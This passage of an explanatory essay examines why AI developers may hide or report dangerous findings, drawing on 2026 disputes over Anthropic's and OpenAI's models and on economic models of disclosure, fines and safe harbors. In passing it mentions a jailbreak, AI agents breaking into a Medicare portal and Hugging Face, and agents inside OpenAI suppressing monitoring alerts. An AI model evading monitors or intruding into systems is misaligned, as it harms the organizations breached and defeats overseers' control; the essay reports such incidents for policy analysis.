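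The government has not confirmed Jassy's role. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). A call could still have prompted that evaluation. A source also told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were already looking for problems.

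Amazon sells AI services that compete with Anthropic's, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. A shutdown would hurt that investment, so rivalry is not an obvious motive. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was deliberately withholding the finding. It knew about the jailbreak before Bessent did, and the published accounts do not mention it telling officials. But the model had been public for only two days when Jassy called, and Anthropic considered the finding minor. It had also said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks would occur. The episode does show that saying nothing about a released model offers a developer little protection, because customers, investors and outside testers can find the same weakness and describe it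 to officials in their own words. A developer has more control over what officials hear about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### Fifty names that came late

A different omission seems to have hurt Anthropic more. Since April the company had been giving selected organizations access to an earlier Mythos model so they could repair their software. It sent the government a list of 111 more organizations, many overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others.

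According to the Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), officials began to consider export controls "after the company [Anthropic] did not identify the new recipients for days". Officials then learned that one recipient was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

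This delay was perhaps the most damaging one in the Anthropic case. Herrera and Nolan, also citing the Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's call gave officials a chance to do what they were already considering, and disclosing the list of names promptly might have kept some of them from considering it. But the list would still have included the suspicious name, so an early disclosure might also have caused a quarrel, though sooner and before the company in question had used the model for long.

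The Post's story relied on unnamed officials, who had an interest in showing that the order was not based on a single jailbreak. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper, and that the story drew attention away from Amazon's role. A source close to Anthropic acknowledged that the government had asked the company to cut off a telecommunications company, but said Anthropic had done so quickly.

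### OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials and got a smaller launch

OpenAI offers the clearest example of a disclosure followed by a restriction. By late June the company had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

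OpenAI agreed. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 customers. According to Fortune (2026), in practice OpenAI sent officials customers' names and they gave feedback. The limited launch began on 26 June, and the restrictions had ended by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, saying it had never needed any.

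OpenAI suffered real harm, but much less than Anthropic did. It lost about 12 days of general sales, did not have to withdraw a product from people already using it, and faced no threat of prosecution. Altman later called the process "very productive" on television, but he had good reason to be polite to officials who would review his next model. At the launch, OpenAI had written that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default".

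It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing. Without the preview, officials might have had no grounds for a request, and the model might have launched on time. But the request came less than two weeks after the order against Fable 5, when any powerful new model was likely to attract attention. If OpenAI had launched without warning, it could have received a letter like Anthropic's.

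### The Pentagon dispute was about permission

The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to a US business. Anthropic challenged it in court, and Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers it legally dubious.

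Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would not allow, and the Pentagon punished it for the refusal. No report of a dangerous capability or an accident was involved. The dispute is relevant here because it affected the later one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the government singled out Anthropic in June because of the February dispute. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, lent that suspicion some support when he celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

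If officials' response to a report depends on whether they like the company, a developer on bad terms with them has more to fear from candor than one on good terms, and it cannot reduce that risk by writing a better report. Mother Jones describes the White House's relations with Anthropic, once hostile, as much improved by September, although the Pentagon had canceled the contract.

### What the law allows

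The order against Fable 5 most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transfer now requires a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that such a letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application involves. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A related rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

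Lawyers doubt that the power extends as far as Lutnick took it. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and Rozenshtein notes that export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law was enough. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Because Anthropic complied and then negotiated, the dispute ended without a court ruling, and it remains unclear whether the next developer must obey a similar order.

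The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies put national defense orders first and supply information about their industries. President Joe Biden used it to require developers to share safety test results, which many Republicans and people in the industry considered an overreach. President Donald Trump dropped that requirement and, according to Axios, had not invoked the act against AI companies by July 2026. A president could try to use it to make a developer give government work priority on its computers, but so far its main use in AI has been to obtain disclosures.

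Secrecy orders are a smaller concern. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can bar an applicant from publishing an invention if a defense agency believes publication would harm national security. The orders last a year, agencies can renew them, and several thousand are in force at any time. But an order applies to an invention in a patent application, so a developer that protects its methods as trade secrets would not risk one by reporting an accident.

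None of these laws plainly allows the government to take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Takings Clause would require the government to pay for an AI developer it seized. Developers have more reason to expect control through licensing. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". But Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing and invites developers to voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

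Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a legal power to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favoritism. After the order, Anthropic complained that the government had acted without a transparent process and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new launches. It did not give these concerns as a reason to tell officials less, and by the end of the month it had promised to tell them more. A company that meant to withhold information for fear of restrictions would be unlikely to announce it, so public statements are poor evidence of how common this motive is.

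### Would earlier candor have brought a milder response?

Fox Business reported that officials in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or paused access when it heard about it.

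Officials who learn of a weakness before a model is released can ask for a delay or a better safeguard. If they learn of it from someone other than the developer, after the model has millions of users, they have less time to act and less reason to trust what the developer tells them next. Their fastest option may also be the least precise, as it was in June, when an order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans.

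The comparison with OpenAI seems to support the officials, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified officials of its release date several times without hearing an objection. Anthropic's safeguards had gone through weeks of testing before the launch, some of it with the US government. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a conflicting report that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Different officials may have taken different positions.

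Both developers disclosed their models' abilities before launch, and both faced restrictions. Anthropic's were harsher, but the company differed from OpenAI in several ways. Its model was already on sale, it had been slow to name 50 recipients, it had argued with officials about the jailbreak, and it had a history with the Pentagon. Any of these could explain the harsher restrictions, but only the delay in naming recipients amounts to a failure of disclosure.

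### Three cases from five months

All three episodes took place under one administration between February and June 2026, and two of them involved the same company. The second episode probably affected the third, because the officials deciding what to do about one model had just pulled another off the market.

Restrictions are also more likely to make news than uneventful briefings. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how often a developer has told officials about a worrying ability and they have done nothing. The accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to in the following months are a partial check on whether disclosure brings restrictions. They led to hearings, formal questions and the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate reports, but to no known order like Lutnick's. However, most of these accidents happened in testing, so the government had no product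 to take off the market.

Like the record of reporting times, this record doesn't include weaknesses that developers successfully hid, so nobody can say whether developers who report weaknesses face restrictions more often than those who hide them.

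## Why staying silent can be the rational choice

Economists have found that a company can often benefit from hiding bad news. Since the early 1980s, they have studied what a company reveals when it knows more than its audience, usually customers or shareholders. They first concluded that silence should not benefit the company, but that conclusion often failed when later economists dropped its assumptions one at a time.

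A simple example illustrates most of the argument. Each developer knows the risk of its own AI model, a number r between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as dangerous as officials can imagine), with all values equally likely. The government imposes delays, conditions or restrictions in proportion to the risk it perceives, so a developer whose model it rates at 0.8 bears a burden of 0.8. Developers want the lightest burden possible. The numbers here and later in the section are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

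### Why silence should look like an admission

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may leave a box unlabeled but may not lie, because customers can count the apples afterward. A customer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, since a merchant with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three".

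The same reasoning applies to the developers. Suppose that at first only those with risks below 0.2 publish proof of their risk. The rest have an average risk of 0.6, so each of them bears a burden of 0.6. A developer at 0.3 would do better to publish proof, as would every other silent developer below 0.6. Once they have done so, the average risk among those still silent is 0.8, which gives everyone below 0.8 a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible model has nothing to gain from publishing.

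Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* and mentioned a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one application. In his model, the decision maker assumes that a company withholds only very unfavorable information, so the company does best to disclose everything.

If AI developers fitted this description, governments would hardly need reporting duties. Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying, and under his conditions it adds nothing. But those conditions are demanding, because proof must be free, lying must be impossible, and the audience must know that the company has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but no official can verify that statement when it comes from a frontier developer.

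Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An agency with a small staff is similarly limited. A developer that ran 50 tests and has room for five in its briefing would pick the five most reassuring. Officials could allow for this if they knew there had been 50. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes unraveling as frequently incomplete in practice, and notes that AI suppliers can highlight good benchmark scores while underreporting safety risks.

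### When reporting is costly in itself

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosing costs the company something. The usual example is a proprietary cost, the value a company loses when rivals learn what it knows. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, subtracts this cost from the company's worth whenever its manager discloses. In the AI example, the cost c covers harm such as a leaked trade secret, in addition to the effect of whatever the government does about the risk.

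The threshold for silence takes three steps, which follow a simplified version of the argument by Kevin Smith of Stanford University, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*:

- A developer that reports bears its true risk plus the cost, r + c.
- Suppose everyone above some threshold t stays silent. Their average risk lies halfway between t and 1, so each of them bears (1 + t)/2.
- A developer exactly at the threshold must find the two choices equally good, so t + c = (1 + t)/2. This gives t = 1 − 2c.

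If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and the riskiest 40 percent of developers stay silent. The government knows this, so it imposes a burden of 0.8 on any developer that doesn't report. That burden matches the average risk of the silent group, but it is too heavy for a developer with a risk of 0.65 and too light for one with a risk of 0.95, the one officials most need to find. If c is 0.5 or higher, no developer reports.

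Smith adds that companies would prefer to commit never to disclose. In the example, the average burden from the government is 0.5 whether or not anyone reports, because officials judge correctly on average. Reporting adds a further burden of 0.2 for the 60 percent who report, or an average of 0.12 across all developers. Each reports because others do, but developers as a group would be better off if nobody did. An industry in that position has a reason to resist reporting rules even if its safest members would use them.

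Economists often criticize the assumption that the cost of disclosure is the same for everyone. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) instead models a cost that grows with how much the company privately knows. Something similar seems likely in AI, because dangerous capabilities are often valuable too. If the cost is 0.4 times the risk, the average cost across all developers is still 0.2, but the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.56, so more of the most dangerous results stay hidden.

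Proprietary costs explain silence about capabilities and security better than silence about accidents. California's short incident reports, for example, would teach a rival little. If a developer withholds one, either the disclosure cost c must include bad publicity or the silence must have another explanation.

### When nobody knows whether there is anything to report

Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, kept disclosure free but dropped the assumption that the audience knows the company has information. Suppose that half of all developers have test results, that this is unrelated to how risky their models are, and that a developer without results cannot prove that it has none. Take 100 developers:

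- Fifty have no results and stay silent because they have nothing to show. Their average risk is 0.5.
- Of the 50 with results, those above a threshold t stay silent. There are 50(1 − t) of them, with an average risk of (1 + t)/2.
- The government cannot tell the two groups apart, so it responds to silence with their combined average: [25 + 25(1 − t²)] / [50 + 50(1 − t)].
- A developer at the threshold is indifferent between proving its risk and joining the silent, so this average must equal t. The equation simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

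About 71 of the 100 developers therefore stay silent. Fifty of them have nothing to report, and the other 21 are hiding results with an average risk of 0.79. Those with nothing to report are also worse off, because they are treated as having a risk of 0.59 when their average risk is only 0.5.

The threshold depends heavily on how many developers officials believe to have results:

| Share of developers with results | Developers withhold results above | Share of results withheld |
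|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% |

Accidents are close to the top row. Services Australia had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had been in its Medicare portal, so it drew no conclusion from OpenAI's silence. Capability tests before a major release are closer to the bottom rows, because officials know that large developers run them. But a developer can still hide a bad result when officials know about the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

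Exceptions for secrecy have a similar effect. One developer, whose policy is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to share relevant evaluations publicly while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". That exception is reasonable, but a reader who notices a gap in the results cannot know whether the developer left out a sensitive method or a bad score. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside a developer, describes an agreement under which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Officials would then know that findings exist, and could ask for them or draw their own conclusions if the developer refused.

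A developer largely decides which tests to run, but the calculation treats having results as a matter of luck. As long as a developer can hide bad results, it benefits from testing because it can disclose only the good ones. In the 50 percent case, a developer with results bears an average burden of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for one without. A law that forbids hiding results removes this advantage, and if reporting is also costly, the developer may prefer not to run the test at all.

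### Vague words instead of proof

Shading often relies on judgments such as "this is unlikely to happen again," which cannot serve as proof the way a log file or a test score can. *Cheap talk* (2025), a set of teaching notes from Duke University, makes a similar distinction for public companies. Assuming truthful disclosure is reasonable for facts that investors can partly check, but less so for earnings forecasts, which a safe harbor protects.

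*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes claims that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. If a developer always wants the lightest possible response, the government learns nothing from its claims, because every developer would send whichever message brought that response. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*. The government can learn from such claims only if it and the developer want partly the same thing.

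Suppose the developer agrees that a more dangerous model needs a stronger response, but always wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the government does. If the risk is 0.8, the government wants a response of 0.8 and the developer wants 0.7. The developer cannot credibly report the exact risk, because if officials believed whatever it reported, it would report 0.7. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to an adviser who always favors lower interest rates and so tells the central bank that inflation is not really a problem.

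The developer can still credibly say "low" or "high":

- Let it say "low" when the risk is below t and "high" when it is above. The government responds with the average of each range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2.
- At a risk of exactly t, the developer wants a response of t − 0.1. It is indifferent between the two words only if that lies halfway between the two responses.
- The halfway point is (1 + 2t)/4. Setting t − 0.1 equal to it gives t = 0.7.

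The government therefore responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. By the same steps, each category has to be 0.4 wider than the next riskier one, so "low" covers 0.7 of the scale and "high" covers 0.3. A third word, such as "medium", would not be credible because three categories would need a scale at least 1.2 long. If the disagreement were only 0.05, three words would be credible, and if it were 0.25 or more, none would be. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such categories exist, but confirmed the theorem.

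"Low" is a vaguer report than "high". It could describe a nearly harmless model or one with a risk of 0.69, while "high" places the risk in the top 30 percent of the scale. Officials who understand the developer's motives know this, and their estimates are right on average. Shading therefore makes their estimates less precise but doesn't systematically mislead them.

The result changes if officials have only two options, such as allowing a launch or halting it. Suppose the government would halt any model with a risk above 0.5. The developer wants every response to be 0.1 lower, so it would support a halt only above 0.6 and reports any risk below that as "low". Models reported as "low" have an average risk of 0.3, so officials sensibly allow them to launch. These include models with risks between 0.5 and 0.6, which the government would have halted had it known. Giving officials more moderate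 options, such as a partial release, would reduce this problem.

Having a second audience can make a developer's statements more credible. Smith describes a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a company wants investors to think demand is high and competitors to think it is low. Neither audience can trust what the company says in private, but a public statement can be informative because exaggerating in either direction hurts the company with one of the two audiences. An AI developer may similarly want investors to think a model is powerful and officials to think it is tame. Confidential reporting protects the developer's secrets, but it also lets the developer tell each audience what it wants that audience to believe.

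A company can lie to a government, but it risks punishment, as Cruise's criminal fine showed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers such cases. A provable lie about the number of break-ins is much more dangerous for a developer than an optimistic forecast, so a company that wants to mislead has more reason to shade its predictions than to misstate facts.

### How long to wait

A company that has found an incident can compare reporting it today with reporting it tomorrow. Waiting may bring a gain, for instance by keeping a launch on schedule. But during that day a victim, a journalist or an employee might reveal the incident, and the company would then lose more than if it had come forward itself. Waiting one more day pays as long as:

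**daily gain > daily chance of exposure × added loss from exposure**

A company might gain $1 million for each day it stays silent but lose an extra $200 million if it is found out before it reports. If the chance of exposure is 0.3 percent a day, another day of silence costs $600,000 on average, which is less than the gain, so the company waits. At 1 percent, it costs $2 million, so the company reports. The average loss equals the gain at 0.5 percent.

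If these figures stay the same, so does the company's best choice, and it reports either at once or not at all. With a 0.3 percent chance of exposure each day, exposure takes about 333 days on average. By then the company has gained $333 million, more than it then loses. A delay of several weeks makes sense only if the figures change. If the added loss grows by $2 million for every day of silence, the company does better to report after about 67 days. Fines and safe harbors also work by changing these figures.

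The rule explains some of the differences between the 2026 cases. Amazon found the weakness in Claude Fable 5 and was talking to the White House within two days of the launch, so Anthropic could have gained very little by waiting. By contrast, an accident during internal use may leave no trace an outsider would recognize. OpenAI's Jason Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach on its own. If so, silence would have been the rational choice under the rule, yet OpenAI reported the breach. It may have thought there was a greater chance of exposure, or it may have cared about something the rule leaves out, such as giving the agency a chance to repair its portal.

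Waiting can be advantageous even without a risk of exposure. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a manager who may learn two facts about a company at different times and can release either, both or neither. It finds that investors respond better to a single fact if it comes out later.

This is surprising, since an early report would seem more honest. Guttman and colleagues explain it by what investors infer about a second fact that the manager has not released. When he releases the first fact late, he may have known the second one all along. But he would have released the second fact at the start if it had been only mildly disappointing, so investors can rule out those values, and it becomes more likely that he never learned it. The possibility of learning something better also gives him a reason to wait.

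OpenAI's four weeks of silence fit this account, though they also fit an honest investigation. A notice sent on 12 August might have lacked the later email's reassurance about patient records and caused more alarm. In the model, however, investors cannot see when the manager learned each fact, whereas Australian officials eventually learned of the delay, which then counted against the company.

### Where AI developers do not fit

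These calculations all assume that the government can act on suspicion. In the example, it raises a silent developer's burden simply because silent developers are riskier on average. If silence brings no burden, unraveling never starts. Real officials usually need evidence or legal grounds, and most would hesitate to restrict a company for reporting nothing. Even the emergency order against Anthropic followed another company's description of a specific weakness.

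Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the government's response may also depend on factors other than risk, so a developer that proves its risk is 0.3 might not face a burden of 0.3.

The models also treat a company as a single person who knows everything the company knows. This is often untrue, as with the paralegal's report at Cruise and the warning that OpenAI missed in May. Companies therefore sometimes stay silent without deciding to, and better incentives will not lead executives to disclose a fact that never reaches them. Even a developer with excellent internal communication may not know r, because tests of dangerous capabilities are imprecise and the next AI model may behave differently.

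In most of these examples, only one company can speak. Officials who also hear from contractors, customers and rival developers can compare their accounts, which should make vague or false statements riskier. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when providing proof is burdensome, each source may reveal less because it expects others to speak. The government can then end up knowing less than if it had relied on fewer sources. For example, two developers that used the same faulty test setup might each leave it to the other to report the fault.

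Repeated dealings can weaken the motive to stay silent. Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, to make the case for hiding as strong as possible, but a frontier developer needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Smith notes that managers of ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than these models of disclosure can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's July notices to organizations that had not noticed the break-ins are hard to explain without some motive of that kind. But a developer has to keep up a reputation for openness, since one that has reported every accident for a year will attract questions when it stops.

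## When penalties and safe harbors make reporting cheaper than silence

If companies are better off staying silent because reporting is costly and discovery is unlikely, legislators can fine them for silence or make reporting less costly. A safe harbor lowers the cost of reporting by reducing liability for companies that meet conditions such as prompt disclosure. An economic model from the 1990s shows why a safe harbor need not make companies less careful, even though it reduces what they owe for accidents they could have prevented.

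### Why a lower penalty can deter just as well

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes an authority that can examine only some of the people who might do harm. It examines each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds responsible, so a person who does harm pays p × s on average. The authority then lets anyone who reports the harm pay a smaller sanction, r, and avoid examination. People report if r is no more than p × s.

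Suppose the fine is $100 million and the authority catches 30 percent of offenders. A company that stays silent pays $30 million on average. If the authority charges companies that report themselves $30 million, they gain nothing by hiding. A company deciding how much to spend on precautions still expects to pay $30 million if it does harm. The 70 percent discount costs the authority nothing on average, because it would have missed 70 percent of offenders anyway.

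The authority also saves the cost of examining companies that report. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. Early reporting could matter even more for AI accidents such as the Medicare breach, where the portal apparently stayed exposed while OpenAI investigated.

The penalty reduction for reporting has to be largest when discovery is least likely. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend a much bigger reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence than for someone who confesses when they have a lot. By that reasoning, Anthropic deserved more leniency for its July 2026 warning to two organizations that had noticed nothing than OpenAI did for admitting to an attack that Hugging Face had already announced.

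### The condition for reporting

In this model, the authority controls everything that a reporter loses. A frontier developer may also lose trade secrets, customers or a launch date. With those losses included, a company that wants to keep its costs down will report when:

**loss from reporting < detection probability × (loss if found out + fine for not reporting)**

In an invented case, a developer would lose $100 million if it reported an incident, and the same amount if it stayed silent and the government found out. The probability of being found out is 0.3. With a $1 million fine for failing to report, silence costs an average of 0.3 × $101 million, or $30.3 million, only $300,000 more than it would without the fine. Reporting costs $100 million, so the developer stays silent.

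To reverse the decision with a fine alone, legislators would have to set it above about $233 million. A safe harbor that cut the loss from reporting to $20 million would also work, even with the $1 million fine. A higher detection probability makes either task easier:

| Detection probability | Fine needed if reporting costs $100 million | Fine needed if reporting costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
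| 0.1 | Above $900 million | Above $100 million |
| 0.3 | Above $233 million | None |
| 0.5 | Above $100 million | None |
| 0.9 | Above $11 million | None |

Governments can make detection more likely. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for tips from AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, could also help. In the example, if such measures raised the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.9, they would have the same effect as adding more than $220 million to the fine.

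A safe harbor can remove only the losses that the law imposes. Suppose a developer that reports would lose $40 million to penalties and damages and $60 million from lost secrets and customers. With complete legal immunity, it would still lose $60 million by reporting, about twice the average cost of silence. To make reporting cheaper than silence, officials would also need a fine above $100 million, a detection probability of about 0.6, or a way to reduce the commercial losses, such as reliable confidentiality.

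The condition also depends on the company knowing whether it has something to report and what penalty it risks. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people stay silent because they underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, or don't realize that they have done anything reportable. They also observed in 1994 that the penalty reductions on offer were often too small to make reporting worthwhile.

### What the AI laws can impose

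American penalties are far below the amounts in the example. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty for failing to report an incident under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Even with that penalty and a 0.9 probability of detection, silence would have been slightly cheaper than reporting in the example, at an average of $99 million compared with $100 million.

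Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of SB 315 and up to $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue companies that break the RAISE Act. A new unit in her office will lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

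The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company would need a turnover of about $7.8 billion for a 3 percent fine to reach the $233 million in the example.

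These are maximum fines, and a company may expect a smaller one or none. It will also consider whether a duty to report covers the incident. If the developer in the example thought there was only an even chance that the duty applied, the fine would have to exceed $467 million to make reporting cheaper than silence. Under the California emergency office's reading of SB 53, OpenAI would have owed no penalty for failing to report the Hugging Face attack.

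Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that state attorneys general responding to harm from AI, including intrusions by AI agents, have generally used broader consumer protection laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair or fraudulent practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

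California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The article mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report.

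The complaint cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers could conclude that candid disclosures give prosecutors evidence. But the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so disclosing less would not clearly have protected the company.

Lawsuits like this one can make silence more attractive even if the liability is the same for reported and discovered accidents. A company that reports is certain to bear the extra liability, while a silent company bears it only if someone discovers the accident. If liability raised both losses in the example from $100 million to $200 million, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile would double to about $467 million.

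### When looking for problems creates liability

A company can avoid the choice between reporting and silence by never finding out that anything is wrong. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this problem for companies that monitor their employees. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Because monitoring increases the expected number of fines, raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

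The American brewer Coors conducted its own environmental review and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state would never have known about the violations without the company's own investigation.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to test a model. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding one. If the test finds one, the developer faces the choice described above, with a loss of $100 million from reporting and a 30 percent chance that silence is detected. If the developer doesn't test, a model with the capability has a 10 percent chance of causing a public incident that costs the company $100 million. The developer would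 then owe no fine for silence, because it would have no result to report.

| Rule | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine for silence | $2 million | $8.1 million |
| $250 million fine for silence | $2 million | $22 million |
| $1 million fine, and a safe harbor that cuts the loss from reporting to $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| The same, plus a $5 million fine for not testing | $6.5 million | $6 million |

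The $250 million fine would make a developer with a bad result report it, but it also makes testing much more expensive than not testing. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties can discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct. The safe harbor lowers the cost of testing, but the developer still tests only when the law requires it, assuming officials notice 90 percent of missing tests. With the $250 million fine and no safe harbor, the fine for not testing would have to exceed $22 million to get the developer to test.

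The example leaves out an important benefit of testing: a developer can fix the problems it finds. If early repairs save the developer more than $4 million on average, it will test under the safe harbor even without a duty to test.

Arlen and Kraakman likewise favor a duty to monitor, since a company that meets it can avoid the extra liability that monitoring would otherwise bring. They warn that courts may not know how much monitoring is enough, and that human effort is harder to judge than equipment such as tape recorders. Officials could check fairly easily whether an AI developer logs what its agents do, but not whether its staff review the logs carefully. Arnold and Llerena argue that if an AI law requires a company to report only what its risk assessments find, and sets no minimum for those assessments, the company does better to skip them or do them badly.

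OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for attempts to get past other organizations' security and into their confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This duty would probably cost OpenAI less than it would cost a competitor that had not already strengthened its monitoring.

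Officials who cannot see how hard a company looked for problems may be able to infer it from how they discovered the violation. In an example from Pfaff and Sanchirico, an agency detects 30 percent of violations at companies that investigate themselves and 15 percent at those that don't. Among the companies it catches, the agency has found a revealing internal document at 70 percent of those that investigated and 20 percent of those that didn't. It can therefore encourage investigation by setting a lower penalty when it has found such a document.

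The article sets the fine at one-third of the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, but its calculation works only if the lower fine is four-thirds of the harm. With that correction, a company's expected fine equals the harm it causes whether or not it investigates, so investigating no longer increases what it expects to pay. Under this rule, a developer whose logs revealed a break-in would pay less than one that kept no logs. This reverses the usual practice of treating internal records mainly as evidence against the company.

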